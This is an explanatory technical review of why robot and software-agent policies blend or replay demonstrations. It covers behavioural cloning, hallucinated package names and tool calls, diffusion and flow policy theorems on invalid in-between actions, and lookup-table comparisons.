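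*Manipulate by Seeing* (Wang, Dasari and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of the problem on a real robot arm. The robot had to push an object to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the way, which it could pass on either side. The team collected 100 demonstrations, half passing on the left and half on the right. They predicted that ordinary behavioural cloning would push the object straight into the obstacle, and it did, failing in all 20 trials.

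The robot's general pushing ability doesn't explain the result. On a pushing task without the obstacle, behavioural cloning succeeded in 70 percent of trials with 100 demonstrations and in all of them with 400. The obstacle task was also feasible with the demonstrations available. A reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action, and was also given reward labels, succeeded in 90 percent of trials. Wang and colleagues' method succeeded in 95 percent. It drew candidate actions from the training data, predicted the result of each, and carried out the one that would bring the robot closest to its goal, so it never averaged left with right.

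### Commands made of separate parts

Discrete actions such as computer commands can't be averaged, but they can still mix when a model takes some parts from one case and some from another. Suppose the only valid commands are "A B" and "C D", and the training data contain them equally often. A model that fills each slot independently picks A or C at random, then B or D at random. It produces "A B", "A D", "C B" and "C D" equally often, so half of its commands are invalid. If the two valid commands had five slots each and no symbols in common, only one output in 16 would be valid.

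Taking the most likely symbol in each slot does not reliably fix this. If the data contain "A B" 40 percent of the time, "C D" 30 percent and "E D" 30 percent, the most common first symbol is A and the most common second symbol is D, so the output is "A D", which no expert used.

Choosing each slot based on the previous one solves the original problem. In the data, B always follows A and D always follows C, so a model with the right conditional probabilities never mixes the two commands. Language models work this way, producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time based on everything before it. If such a model produces a mixed command, its learned conditional probabilities must be wrong. For example, if a model gives D a 2 percent chance after A, 2 percent of its commands that start with A will be invalid.

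Such errors are more likely when valid commands share parts. Suppose the valid commands are "A X B" and "C X D". A model that predicts each part from only the previous one has the same input, X, in both cases, so it again gets half the commands wrong. To choose correctly between B and D, it also needs the first part of the command. Language models have access to everything that came before, but they may give the first part too little weight, especially if the command was rare in their training data.

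### Package names that merge two real ones

Software agents have produced at least one well-documented error of this form. Programs often rely on packages, reusable code that developers download by name from a public registry. Two real packages for updating JavaScript code are jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that instructions for AI agents had begun to refer to "react-codeshift", which did not exist. The name combines "react" from react-codemod with "shift" from jscodeshift, joined by "code", which appears in both.

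Eriksen, a security researcher, found the name by searching public code for commands that install packages and checking whether those packages existed. In January 2026, Eriksen registered it as a harmless placeholder before an attacker could use it to distribute malware. By then 237 code repositories referred to it. All of them traced back to one change from October 2025, which added 47 sets of agent instructions written by a language model, so people had copied a single blend many times. After an initial burst of automated scans, the placeholder still got one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions. Nobody recorded the model's probabilities when it wrote the name, so the merger is an inference from the spelling, though a persuasive one.

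Researchers have measured how often models invent package names, but not how often the invented names are mergers of real ones. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from the code's install commands, asked the models which packages the tasks required, and checked all the names against the registries' lists. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7 percent did not match an existing package.

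The same errors often recurred. When Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to invented names and ran each ten more times, 43 percent of the names came back every time, while 39 percent never did. A name that returns in all ten runs is probably not an unlucky random choice, which suggests that the learned probabilities favour the wrong name. The names also rarely matched deleted packages. According to Socket, a software-security company, only 0.17 percent matched packages that the Python registry had removed between 2020 and 2022.

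Newer models make fewer of these errors. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked each name against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of package mentions were invented. The five models had 104 invented names in common, 54 of them one character away from a real name. Churilov suggests that the models share these names because they learned informal names from the same web pages or extended a naming convention too far, neither of which involves merging two packages. Churilov separately suggests that Python's varied naming styles give models more ways to combine parts of names, which is the closest of these explanations to blending.

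*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) gives a better picture of the kinds of error, using Rust, another programming language. It found that 22 percent of 48,494 package references were invalid. Almost half of the errors were real parts of Rust's standard library that the models had treated as separate packages. Of the rest, 86 percent were within five character edits of a real name, and a third lacked a hyphen that the real name had, as in "httpresponse" for "http-response". With standard-library errors again excluded, 39 percent of the invented names that recurred most often came from other programming languages or platforms. Those look more like replay, with the model using a remembered name where it doesn't apply.

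Spelling distance can't separate these explanations. "React-codeshift" is five edits from react-codemod, so a count of near misses would include it along with missing hyphens and typing errors. The registries are also so crowded that a short distance doesn't show where a name came from. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 shared names were within two edits of some real package. Some invented names combine a real name with a common ending. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, lists "sklearn-ai" and "pyyamlplus" among the nonexistent names. These could be blends of a package name and a naming habit, but no second package is clearly involved.

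Agents can also mix parts of different tool calls. A tool call is a structured command with a tool's name and a set of arguments. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) uses the term "borrowed signature" for a call that names one tool but has the arguments of another. A format check can reject such a call only if the borrowed arguments break the named tool's rules. If a tool for reading files and a tool for deleting them both require just a file path, the check would miss a call that names the delete tool but has arguments meant for the read tool, and the file would be deleted.

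Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to induce invalid calls. When the models wrote their calls as free-form text, between 13 and 57 percent were invalid. When the interface enforced each tool's format, most models stayed at or below 5 percent. These figures cover all kinds of invalid call, with no separate rate for borrowed signatures. In ordinary work, *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9 percent of 4,398 runs by coding agents, including almost a third of the runs that solved their task. It attributes these errors to agents not checking their assumptions against the actual state of the files and tools, which is a different cause from blending. The evidence shows that merged commands occur, but their share of all invalid commands is unknown.

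### Changing from left to right

A mixture can be harmful even when the demonstrations don't conflict. In the earlier example, a car learned to pass left of obstacles on the right and right of obstacles on the left. Let $s$ be the obstacle's sideways position in metres and $\pi(s)$ the policy's swerve, with demonstrated values of −1 for passing left and +1 for passing right. The car must swerve at least half a metre in either direction.

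Standard neural networks are continuous functions, so their raw output can't jump as the input changes. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous policy that outputs −1 at one obstacle position and +1 at another must also output every value in between. It will therefore drive straight ahead for some obstacle position. No choice of training loss or amount of data can remove this point.

Training can make the dangerous range of positions very narrow, however. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest rate at which the output can change as the input changes:

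$$|\pi(s) - \pi(s')| \le L\,|s - s'|$$

To cross from −0.5 to +0.5, the output must change by 1, which requires the obstacle's position to change by at least $1/L$. The band of bad positions is therefore at least 10 centimetres wide when $L = 10$, but can be as narrow as 1 millimetre when $L = 1000$. At these minimum widths, the bands contain 5 percent and 0.05 percent of obstacles if obstacles are equally likely to appear anywhere across a 2-metre stretch. A hundred random tests would almost certainly hit the wide band but would miss the narrow one about 95 percent of the time. A policy that is steep elsewhere but gentle near the switch will have a band wider than the minimum. Datres and colleagues prove a related limit for policies that turn random noise into actions.

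A steep switch can also cause problems, because near the switching point a tiny error in the camera's estimate can change the output from left to right. Either choice would be fine if the car kept to it, but if the car swerves left and then right, these individually valid commands mix over time and it travels roughly straight ahead. Robot policies often reduce this problem by predicting a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and carrying out several of them before choosing again.

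The continuity argument also assumes that the valid actions fall into disconnected pieces. If the policy controls speed as well as steering, it can brake as the obstacle approaches the centre and turn the wheels while the car is stationary, without passing through an invalid action. Stopping connects the left-hand manoeuvres to the right-hand ones. The set of valid actions still isn't convex, because averaging a fast left turn and a fast right turn gives driving fast straight ahead. A continuous policy therefore needs a connected set to switch safely between manoeuvres, but every average is safe only if the set is convex. Training on squared error does not favour the safe route unless the demonstrations include braking.

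### When averaging helps

Averaging is useful when the demonstrations differ only through human error. Suppose people reach for the same cup in the same way, but their hands end up about 2 centimetres from the ideal position, in random directions. If each demonstration has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors are independent, the average of $n$ demonstrations has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Averaging 25 demonstrations therefore reduces the typical error to 0.4 centimetres, whereas replaying one of them leaves it at 2 centimetres. Averaging does not remove an error that all the demonstrators share, such as always reaching slightly too high.

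Many standard robot tasks seem to have only about one mode of action per situation. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes in several datasets by grouping similar situations and clustering the action sequences that followed. On four artificial tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, the method recovered almost exactly the right numbers. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, it gave about 1.01 modes per situation for sequences of 10 actions and 1.03 for sequences of 30. Estimates for four other simulated benchmarks ranged from 1.005 to 1.23. Policies trained by ordinary regression remained competitive on these benchmarks, even though researchers had used the benchmarks to evaluate methods designed for actions with several modes.

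The surgical grasping data differed, with an estimated 1.47 modes for sequences of 10 actions and 2.27 for sequences of 30. The number rises with length because movements to the left and right can begin alike and separate later. A low average can also hide a few important choices. If one situation in 50 has two modes and the rest have one, the average is only 1.02, yet every run may pass through that situation and fail there.

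## Do diffusion and flow policies avoid invalid in-between actions?

Diffusion and flow policies avoid most invalid in-between actions, but not all. These policies turn random noise into an action in several refinement steps. When Datres and colleagues trained a flow policy on the 90 tissue-grasping demonstrations on which ordinary regression had failed, the robot grasped safely in 19 of 20 runs and used both sides about equally. In the other run, it reached for the forbidden spot in the middle.

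### How noise becomes an action

Unlike a regression policy, a diffusion policy takes random noise as an extra input, so it can produce different actions in the same situation. During training, engineers add noise to a demonstrated action, and the network learns to predict the clean action from the noisy one, given the situation and the noise level. Some versions predict the noise instead, which is equivalent. When the robot acts, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves part of the way towards its current prediction as the noise level falls.

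Training still uses squared error, so the network still learns an average. But this average gives most weight to the demonstrated actions that were likely to produce the current noisy value. Suppose the demonstrations contain swerves of −1 and +1 equally often. If the noisy value is $x$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best prediction of the clean swerve $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$$

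When the noise is high, $x$ carries little information about which swerve it came from, and the prediction is close to 0. When the noise is low, an $x$ clearly to the right of centre almost certainly came from +1. The following example starts at $x = 2$ with a noise level of 4. At each step, the noise level halves and $x$ moves halfway to the prediction. The last prediction is the action.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Current value $x$ | Predicted swerve |
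|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The early predictions are blends, but the car never acts on them. A start at −2 leads to −1 in the same way. The network can learn an average at every step and still finish at one of the demonstrated actions, so researchers expected these policies to avoid averaged actions.

Flow policies work similarly. In training, engineers pair a noise sample $u$ with a demonstrated action $a$, pick a point on the line between them, and train the network to predict the direction $a - u$ at that point. After training, the robot follows the predicted directions in steps from noise to an action. Datres and colleagues used 10 steps for their flow policies and 100 for their diffusion policies. The method is common in vision-language-action models (VLAs), large robot policies that take images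 and an instruction and output actions. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, give π0.5 and GR00T N1 as examples.

Even with the best possible predictions, some starts in this example end in a collision. A start at exactly 0 stays at 0, and starts very close to 0 don't get far enough away in five steps. If the car must swerve at least half a metre and the starting values have a standard deviation of 4, about 0.8 percent of them end in a collision, between −0.5 and +0.5. A sixth step, at a noise level of 0.125, reduces the share to about 0.02 percent. But near 0, the prediction at that step has to change 64 times as fast as its input, and a network may not learn such a steep function. If the network in the five-step version learned only a quarter of the correct steepness for its last prediction, the share of collisions would rise to 3.3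 percent.

### Earlier evidence from image models

Researchers had already found this kind of smoothing in image generation. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) started with a much simpler task than images, training a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. They then drew 100 million samples from the model, and some lay between neighbouring clusters, where there were no training data.

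These in-between samples became rarer with more training data and more refinement steps. They were also rarer between clusters that were farther apart. When the cluster at 3 was moved to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, the model mixed only nearest neighbours.

The network produced in-between samples because it learned a smoother version of its target function, which jumps sharply between clusters at low noise levels. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact function, they saw no in-between samples.

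In one experiment, a model was trained on pictures with three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. No training picture had the same shape twice, but about 5 percent of the generated ones did. These pictures were not pixel-by-pixel averages, but in the network's internal representation, pictures with two squares lay between pictures with a square at the top and pictures with a square at the bottom. A robot policy might likewise mix two plans internally and produce a movement that isn't the numerical average of any two demonstrations, which would make the mixture harder to recognise.

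A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with extra or missing fingers. Aithal and colleagues attribute this to the same mechanism, but the evidence is weaker because they did not trace these errors to particular modes. They also found that the model's prediction of the finished sample kept changing in the last steps for samples that ended up invalid. Discarding these unstable samples removed 95 percent of the in-between numbers and kept 98 percent of the valid ones. For hands, it removed 80 percent of the invalid samples and kept 81 percent of the valid ones.

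### Why some in-between actions remain

Soh and Lim proved that a policy of this kind cannot cover two separated modes without sometimes producing an invalid action, which they call an action hallucination. The theorem concerns a single situation. It assumes that the noise space is connected, so that a continuous path joins any two noise values, and that the action changes continuously with the noise. Both hold for Gaussian noise and standard diffusion and flow networks. The valid actions must form at least two disconnected pieces, and any action close enough to a forbidden one must also be forbidden. The proof has four steps:

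1. Take one noise value that leads to a left-hand action and one that leads to a right-hand action, and join them by a path.
2. The action changes continuously along this path. Since the left-hand and right-hand actions are disconnected, it must become forbidden somewhere on the way.
3. By continuity, all noise values close enough to that point also lead to forbidden actions.
4. Gaussian noise falls in any such region with positive probability.

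In the earlier continuity argument, only a narrow band of obstacle positions was dangerous. Here the policy draws fresh noise for each action, so the danger exists in every situation where it covers both modes. The theorem assumes that the policy has perfect information about its surroundings, so better cameras would not remove the problem. More demonstrations would not remove it either, as long as the policy covers both modes.

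A positive probability can still be too small to matter. With the exact function in Aithal and colleagues' experiment, in-between samples were possible in principle, yet none appeared. Soh and Lim therefore also derived a lower bound on the probability $H$ of an invalid action. It uses these quantities:

- $M$ is the number of modes, and $p_i$ is the probability that the policy's action falls in mode $i$.
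- $W$ is half the width of the gap between modes. Any two modes are at least $2W$ apart, and every action outside a mode but within $W$ of it is forbidden.
- $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the map from noise to action.
- $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The bound is

$$H \ge \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + W/L\big) - p_i\Big] - q$$

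The tail term $q$ is the probability of drawing noise outside a ball of typical values. Including it means $L$ has to describe only the noise inside the ball. Strictly, $p_i$ then also counts only draws from inside the ball.

Moving the action by $W$ requires changing the noise by at least $W/L$. Each mode's region of noise space therefore has a shell of thickness $W/L$ around it, in which every noise value leads to a forbidden action. The shells of different modes don't overlap, so their probabilities add. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the least probability each shell can have.

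For two equally likely modes, $p_1 = p_2 = p = (1-H)/2$. If we ignore $q$, substituting this into the bound and simplifying gives

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + W/L\big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \Phi(-W/L)$$

and therefore

$$H = 1 - 2p \ge 2\,\Phi(W/L) - 1$$

So at least 8 percent of actions are invalid when $W/L = 0.1$, and at least 0.8 percent when $W/L = 0.01$. In the five-step swerving example, $W$ is 0.5 and $L$ is about 53, so the bound is 0.75 percent. The actual share was 0.82 percent, so the bound can be quite tight.

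The same calculation for more modes, again equally likely and without the tail term, gives these minimum shares of invalid actions:

| Number of modes $M$ | $W/L = 0.1$ | $W/L = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 18.2% | 2.0% |

Soh and Lim tested the theory by drawing a million samples per setting from small flow and diffusion models whose valid actions formed parallel strips in a plane. The share of invalid actions could rise roughly in proportion to the number of strips covered, and also rose with $W/L$.

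The bound grows with the width of the gap if $L$ stays fixed, whereas Aithal and colleagues found fewer in-between samples when the clusters were further apart. The two results are compatible because $L$ can also grow. One likely reason for the fewer in-between samples is that, when the modes are far apart, samples move toward one of them early, while the noise level is high and the function still changes gradually. Few samples then remain near the middle in the last steps, where the network is too smooth.

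Moving a robot arm one centimetre left, right or straight ahead is usually harmless. But Soh and Lim point out that the gap between valid actions reappears when a policy predicts a whole action chunk, because the sequence must pass an obstacle on one side or the other. Even with small commands, a safe movement between two good ones can lead to a dead end. The risk also accumulates over a task. If a robot makes ten such choices and each has a 0.8 percent chance of being invalid, about 8 percent of its runs will contain an invalid action.

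### Invalid actions or dropped modes

A policy can reduce its invalid actions by switching more steeply between modes or by using some modes less. Suppose $W/L = 0.1$ and the policy goes left only 1 percent of the time. By Soh and Lim's bound, at least 0.7 percent of its actions are invalid, compared with 8 percent for an even split between left and right. That is still about seven invalid actions for every ten that go left. The bound reaches zero only when the policy never goes left.

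Dropping a mode is often harmless, but it removes an alternative that the robot may need later, for example if something blocks the right-hand side. Engineers also tend to favour smooth networks because they train more stably, but smoothness lowers $L$, which leaves the policy with more invalid actions or fewer modes. One way to avoid this tradeoff is to make a discrete choice between left and right before generating the movement, which breaks the continuity that the theorem relies on.

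Datres and colleagues proved a matching inequality. They call the probability of an action outside all the modes the bridge mass, $B$. If $N$ modes each have a probability above some threshold $\tau$, and the modes are at least $\Delta$ apart, then

$$L\,B \ge (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Since the product $L\,B$ has a minimum, halving the smallest possible bridge mass requires a policy that can switch twice as steeply.

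They examined this trade-off on four simulated navigation tasks. The policy received one picture of the scene and planned the whole path, 60 steps long, without replanning. To measure the transitions, the team chose 100 pairs of noise values that led to different routes and tested 101 points along the line between each pair. They estimated steepness from the jump between routes and divided it by the distance between those routes. The results for the flow policy were:

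| Task | Valid routes | Relative steepness | Invalid points between routes | Successful paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle: two ways round obstacles | 2 | 7.9 | Almost none | 100% |
| Sequential: two left-or-right choices in a row | 4 | 17.7 | Almost none | 99% |
| Radial: goals in all directions | 16 | 2.6 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor: parallel passages to one goal | 16 | 1.7 | 55% | 41% |

The policy found nearly all the routes in every task, so the failures on the two hardest tasks did not come from dropping modes. Diffusion policies had a similar pattern, with average success rates of 100, 89, 44 and 41 percent. Regression never succeeded on any task.

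These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate steepness as the cause, because the tasks with gentle transitions also had many more routes. A path also counted as a failure if it ended too far from a valid endpoint or was too short. Another policy sampled from a discrete set of codes instead of continuous noise and still succeeded only 52 percent of the time on each of the 16-route tasks. Continuity in the noise may therefore explain only part of the failures. But that policy drew two codes independently and combined them, so it may also have produced mixtures.

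The surgical robot made one invalid grasp in 20 runs. That is too little data to test the bound, because it is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.1 to 25 percent. The policy that had learned to use only one side grasped the forbidden spot twice in 20 runs, so dropping a mode did not prevent invalid grasps either.

### Missing a narrow target

An action that doesn't mix two modes can still be invalid because it narrowly misses a target. To grasp a mug or put a peg in a hole, a robot must be accurate in several respects at once. Soh and Lim describe an action by $d$ numbers and assume that valid actions lie within a tolerance $\delta$ of a surface with $k < d$ dimensions. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume of the valid region shrinks like $\delta^{d-k}$, so the policy must concentrate its probability more densely.

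In the mug example, an action has seven numbers for the hand's position and orientation, but only the angle around the mug and the height can be chosen freely. The other five dimensions all have to be right, so halving the tolerance in those dimensions requires the probability density to be $2^5 = 32$ times as high.

As the tolerance shrinks, there are three possible outcomes:

- Collapse: the policy squeezes a wide range of noise values into a tiny range of actions.
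- Fold: the policy maps many separate noise values to the same action.
- Hallucinate: the policy does neither well enough, and many of its actions are invalid.

To keep the share of invalid actions at or below $\eta$, the policy must satisfy

$$N_\delta\,\sigma_*^{-d} \ge \frac{1-\eta}{C\,\rho_{\max}}\;\delta^{-(d-k)}$$

Here $N_\delta$ is the largest number of noise values that lead to the same action, and $\sigma_*$ is the smallest factor by which the policy scales small distances in noise space. The constant $C$ depends on the surface, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest density of the noise. In theory, every step of a flow policy is reversible, so two different noise values can't lead to the same action. This means that $N_\delta = 1$ and the policy must collapse.

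Collapse in this sense is useful and is different from dropping modes. In the swerving example, starting values of 2 and 4 both end at almost exactly +1. A good policy moves noise samples closer together within each mode and farther apart between modes.

Refining an action in several steps makes the squeezing easier. If each step can shrink distances by at most half, halving the mug tolerance raises the minimum number of steps by only 5/7. In Soh and Lim's simulated version of the mug task, the share of invalid grasps rose sharply as the tolerance tightened, and each step had to squeeze less when there were more steps.

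How engineers should fix an invalid action depends on whether the policy mixed several demonstrations or imprecisely copied one. A grasp that misses by a few millimetres may be a slightly inaccurate copy of one demonstration. If so, the policy needs greater precision, and a better way of choosing between modes would not help.

### When the theorems apply

The bounds on in-between actions apply only to a policy that covers several modes in the same situation. If a policy always goes right when the obstacle is in the centre, its noise does not force it to produce in-between actions there. But if it goes left for obstacles elsewhere, there is still a band of obstacle positions between the two cases where its actions are dangerous, because for any fixed noise value the action changes continuously with the obstacle's position.

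Standard simulated benchmarks may rarely require a policy to choose between distinct actions, since Datres and colleagues estimated close to one mode per situation in most of them. The policies' scores are consistent with this. On LIBERO, regression succeeded in 93.6 percent of runs and the flow policy in 92.3 percent. On Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks, regression succeeded in 57.7 percent and the flow policy in 34.1 percent. The flow policy did better on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. On a scale from 0 to 1, the block's overlap with its target was 0.83 for the flow policy and 0.72 for regression. But that advantage need not come from covering several modes. Datres and colleagues and Soh and Lim both cite Pan and colleagues, who attribute the success of such policies on common benchmarks mainly to repeated refinement and to the noise added in training.

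Variety across runs can also be misleading. In another benchmark, a robot pushes two blocks to two targets and can start with either block. The regression policy placed 1.99 of the 2 blocks on average and used the two orders about equally. Regression gives only one action per situation, so this variety must have come from differences in the situations, such as the starting positions. After 200 passes through the training data, the flow policy also used both orders about equally and placed 1.61 blocks on average. After 1,000 passes, it used the same order in every sequence it completed and placed an average of 0.47 blocks. To find out whether a policy covers several modes in one situation, researchers have to run it repeatedly from the same starting position with different noise.

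## Do robot policies trained on few demonstrations blend cases or replay one?

Diffusion policies trained on few demonstrations mostly replay one of them. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 30 demonstrations to train a robot arm to grasp a cup. They then put the cup in new places, added distracting objects, and replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. In every test, the policy's movement closely matched one from its training data.

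Replaying one demonstration avoids the collision that comes from blending two manoeuvres, but the remembered movement may not suit the new situation. Not all policies replay, since another type blended the same demonstrations, and diffusion policies can stop copying when their data are dense enough.

### Thirty demonstrations and a cup

Engineers typically train diffusion policies with over 100 million parameters on 50 to 200 demonstrations. They also keep training after the error on held-out demonstrations starts to rise, which normally means the model is fitting its examples too closely to do well on new ones. He et al. tested whether stopping earlier would help. The held-out error was lowest after about 650 training steps, but the policy's actions at that point were still far from the demonstrated ones, even in situations from its training data.

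They proposed that the trained policy works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one and returning the movement recorded with it. To test this, they recorded one demonstration for each of 30 evenly spaced cup positions, leaving out a square in the middle of the table. The data therefore contained no conflicting actions for the same position. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist.

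He and colleagues measured replay with a similarity score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau, \tau_1)}{s(\tau_1, \tau_2)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the policy's movement, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the closest and second-closest demonstrations, and $s$ is the average distance between matching points on two movements. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between the two demonstrations scores 0.5. If the demonstrations are 4 centimetres apart and the policy stays 1 centimetre from the closest, the score is 0.75.

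| Test | What interpolation would produce | What the policy produced |
|---|---|---|
| Cup between training positions | A movement between the recorded ones | A close match to one of the four nearest demonstrations |
| Cup moved slowly through the empty square | Some interpolation, getting worse towards the middle | A close match to one demonstration |
| Cup moved out of the fixed camera's view | Gradually worse movements | A close match to one demonstration |
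| Distracting objects, new lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog | Worse or erratic movements | A close match to one demonstration, usually one of the same one or two |

Suppose the cup is halfway between two training positions that are 10 centimetres apart. A blend of the two movements would reach it, while a replay would close the gripper 5 centimetres to one side, so blending is safer here. The arm might recover by looking again and switching to another recorded movement, but it would still be limited to the recorded ones. The score measures recall, not success, and He and colleagues do not claim that the replayed movements were effective.

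The cat and dog result is also less extreme than it sounds, because the picture replaced only the fixed camera's view. The wrist camera still showed the real scene, and the cup stood at a training position. Across seven scenes with distractors, altered lighting or replaced images, the policy matched the correct demonstration in five. In the other two, it matched a demonstration for a different cup position, so the movement might look normal to someone watching only the arm until the gripper missed.

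The score depends on how far apart the demonstrations are, which is a weakness in larger datasets. A policy that strays 1 centimetre from a recorded movement scores 0.9 if the nearest other recording is 10 centimetres from that movement, but 0.5 if it is 2 centimetres from it. The same copying error therefore looks like replay in sparse data and like blending in dense data. Blends of more than two cases can also score below 0.5. If four demonstrations lie at the corners of a square, their average scores about 0.29.

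### A lookup table in place of the policy

If the policy only looks up movements, an actual lookup table should do about as well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its network converts the two camera images and the position of the robot's hand into a short list of numbers. It learns to give similar lists to two altered copies of the same frame and different lists to different frames. The robot finds the stored frame whose list is most similar to the current one and carries out the movement recorded from that point. ALT can also flag a scene as unfamiliar when no stored frame is similar enough.

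The team compared ALT with the diffusion policy and with a simpler nearest-neighbour method that compares images pixel by pixel. The table gives results for cups at training positions:

| Method | Correct demonstration retrieved | Task completed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | 100% | 63.3% | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 2.65 s |
| ALT | 100% | 100% | 0.009 s |

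ALT was almost 300 times as fast as the diffusion policy and took up 45.5 megabytes, compared with the policy's 5.3 gigabytes. Pixel comparison retrieved the right demonstrations, but the robot often failed to complete the task, probably in part because small errors changed the camera images as the arm moved, and raw pixels are a poor measure of which stored frame is relevant.

ALT's equal success shows that a policy can succeed on a task like this without being able to create new movements. It doesn't prove that the diffusion policy does the same computation as ALT, since two quite different methods can both grasp a cup that stands where it stood in training. A policy can also vary its movements without creating new ones. Videos on the project page for *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* show ALT producing several different movements for the same cup position, all taken from its demonstrations.

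The main real-world evidence comes from one short task with few demonstrations. In a workshop version of the paper, He et al. added two simulated benchmarks and wrote that ALT would probably not scale well to large datasets.

A 2026 version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compared three kinds of policy trained on the same data. The diffusion policy again replayed demonstrations and was surprisingly robust in unfamiliar situations. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which predicts an action chunk in one pass instead of refining it from noise, blended demonstrations and coped poorly with unfamiliar situations. A large pretrained robot model, GR00T, interpolated but was also robust. Since all three learned from the same demonstrations, sparse data alone can't explain replay. But ACT differs from the diffusion policy in both network and training method, so this comparison doesn't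 show which difference causes the blending.

### Regression with the same networks

To separate the two, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues trained regression and flow policies with identical networks in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025). For regression, they set the network's noise and refinement-step inputs to zero. They compared the policies on 28 benchmarks whose inputs included camera images, exact object positions, three-dimensional scans and written instructions.

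Regression and flow policies succeeded about equally often on most tasks. Flow policies were more than 5 percent better on only a few tasks, all requiring high precision. The choice of network usually mattered more than the choice between regression and flow. Pan and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had overstated the advantage of generative policies because they gave those policies better networks than the regression policies.

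This result is surprising if flow policies succeed because they avoid averaging conflicting actions. Pan and colleagues therefore checked whether their flow policies had learned conflicting actions at all. They drew 64 noise samples for each situation, averaged the 64 resulting actions, and had the robot carry out the average. If a policy covers several modes, this average should often fail. Success rates hardly changed:

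| Task | One random noise sample | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 |

They also sampled actions in individual situations where two options seemed equally good. In Push-T, the robot can push the T-shaped block from the left or the right when it is lined up with the block's axis of symmetry, but all the sampled movements went to the same side. The actions sampled in ambiguous Kitchen and Tool-Hang situations didn't form separate clusters either.

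Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. A robot's observation has many dimensions, and covering $d$ dimensions with only two values in each takes $2^d$ points, or about a million for $d = 20$. A few hundred demonstrations therefore almost never contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. For example, one expert may pass left of an obstacle under bright light while another passes right of it under slightly dimmer light. A person would see these as the same situation, but a network can treat them as two, each with one correct action, and fit both by switching quickly from left to right as the observation changes.

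Behaviour can still vary between runs. On the Kitchen benchmark, where the robot can do its subtasks in different orders, regression and flow policies varied the order to a similar degree over 1,000 runs. As in Datres and colleagues' block-pushing task, this variety comes from differences between situations.

Pan and colleagues tested whether repeated refinement helps a flow policy switch more sharply between remembered cases. They slightly disturbed the robot and measured how much the policy's next action changed. The flow policies were less sensitive than the regression policies on every task the researchers measured. On Push-T with exact object positions as input, the average sensitivity was 0.45 for flow and 0.90 for regression.

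Hidden conflicts between demonstrations may still account for part of the flow policies' advantage on precise tasks. On Tool-Hang, flow averaged a 0.78 success rate and regression 0.58. The team collected new demonstrations from a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so that each situation had exactly one correct action. With these demonstrations, flow averaged 0.72 and regression 0.64, which narrowed the gap from 0.20 to 0.08. Since flow was still ahead, conflicting demonstrations can't be the whole explanation.

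### A second look at the action

Pan and colleagues traced most of the remaining advantage to a combination of repeated refinement and training noise. They showed this with a policy that makes only two passes through the network. If $o$ is the observation, the policy $\pi$ first makes a rough prediction $a_0$ and then refines it into the final action $a$:

$$a_0 = \pi(o,\, 0,\, 0), \qquad a = \pi(o,\; 0.9\,a_0,\; 0.9)$$

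The last input indicates which pass the network is making. In training, the network learns to output the demonstrated action on both passes. The second pass receives 0.9 times that action plus a little noise, so the network learns to correct an imperfect first guess. No noise is added when the robot acts, so the policy always gives the same action for the same observation.

The two-pass policy matched the flow policies' performance overall. The following results are for Tool-Hang with one type of network:

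| Policy | Passes | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 0.46 |
| Training noise only | 1 | 0.54 |
| Refinement only | 2 | 0.33 |
| Refinement and training noise | 2 | 0.74 |
| Flow | 9 | 0.66 |

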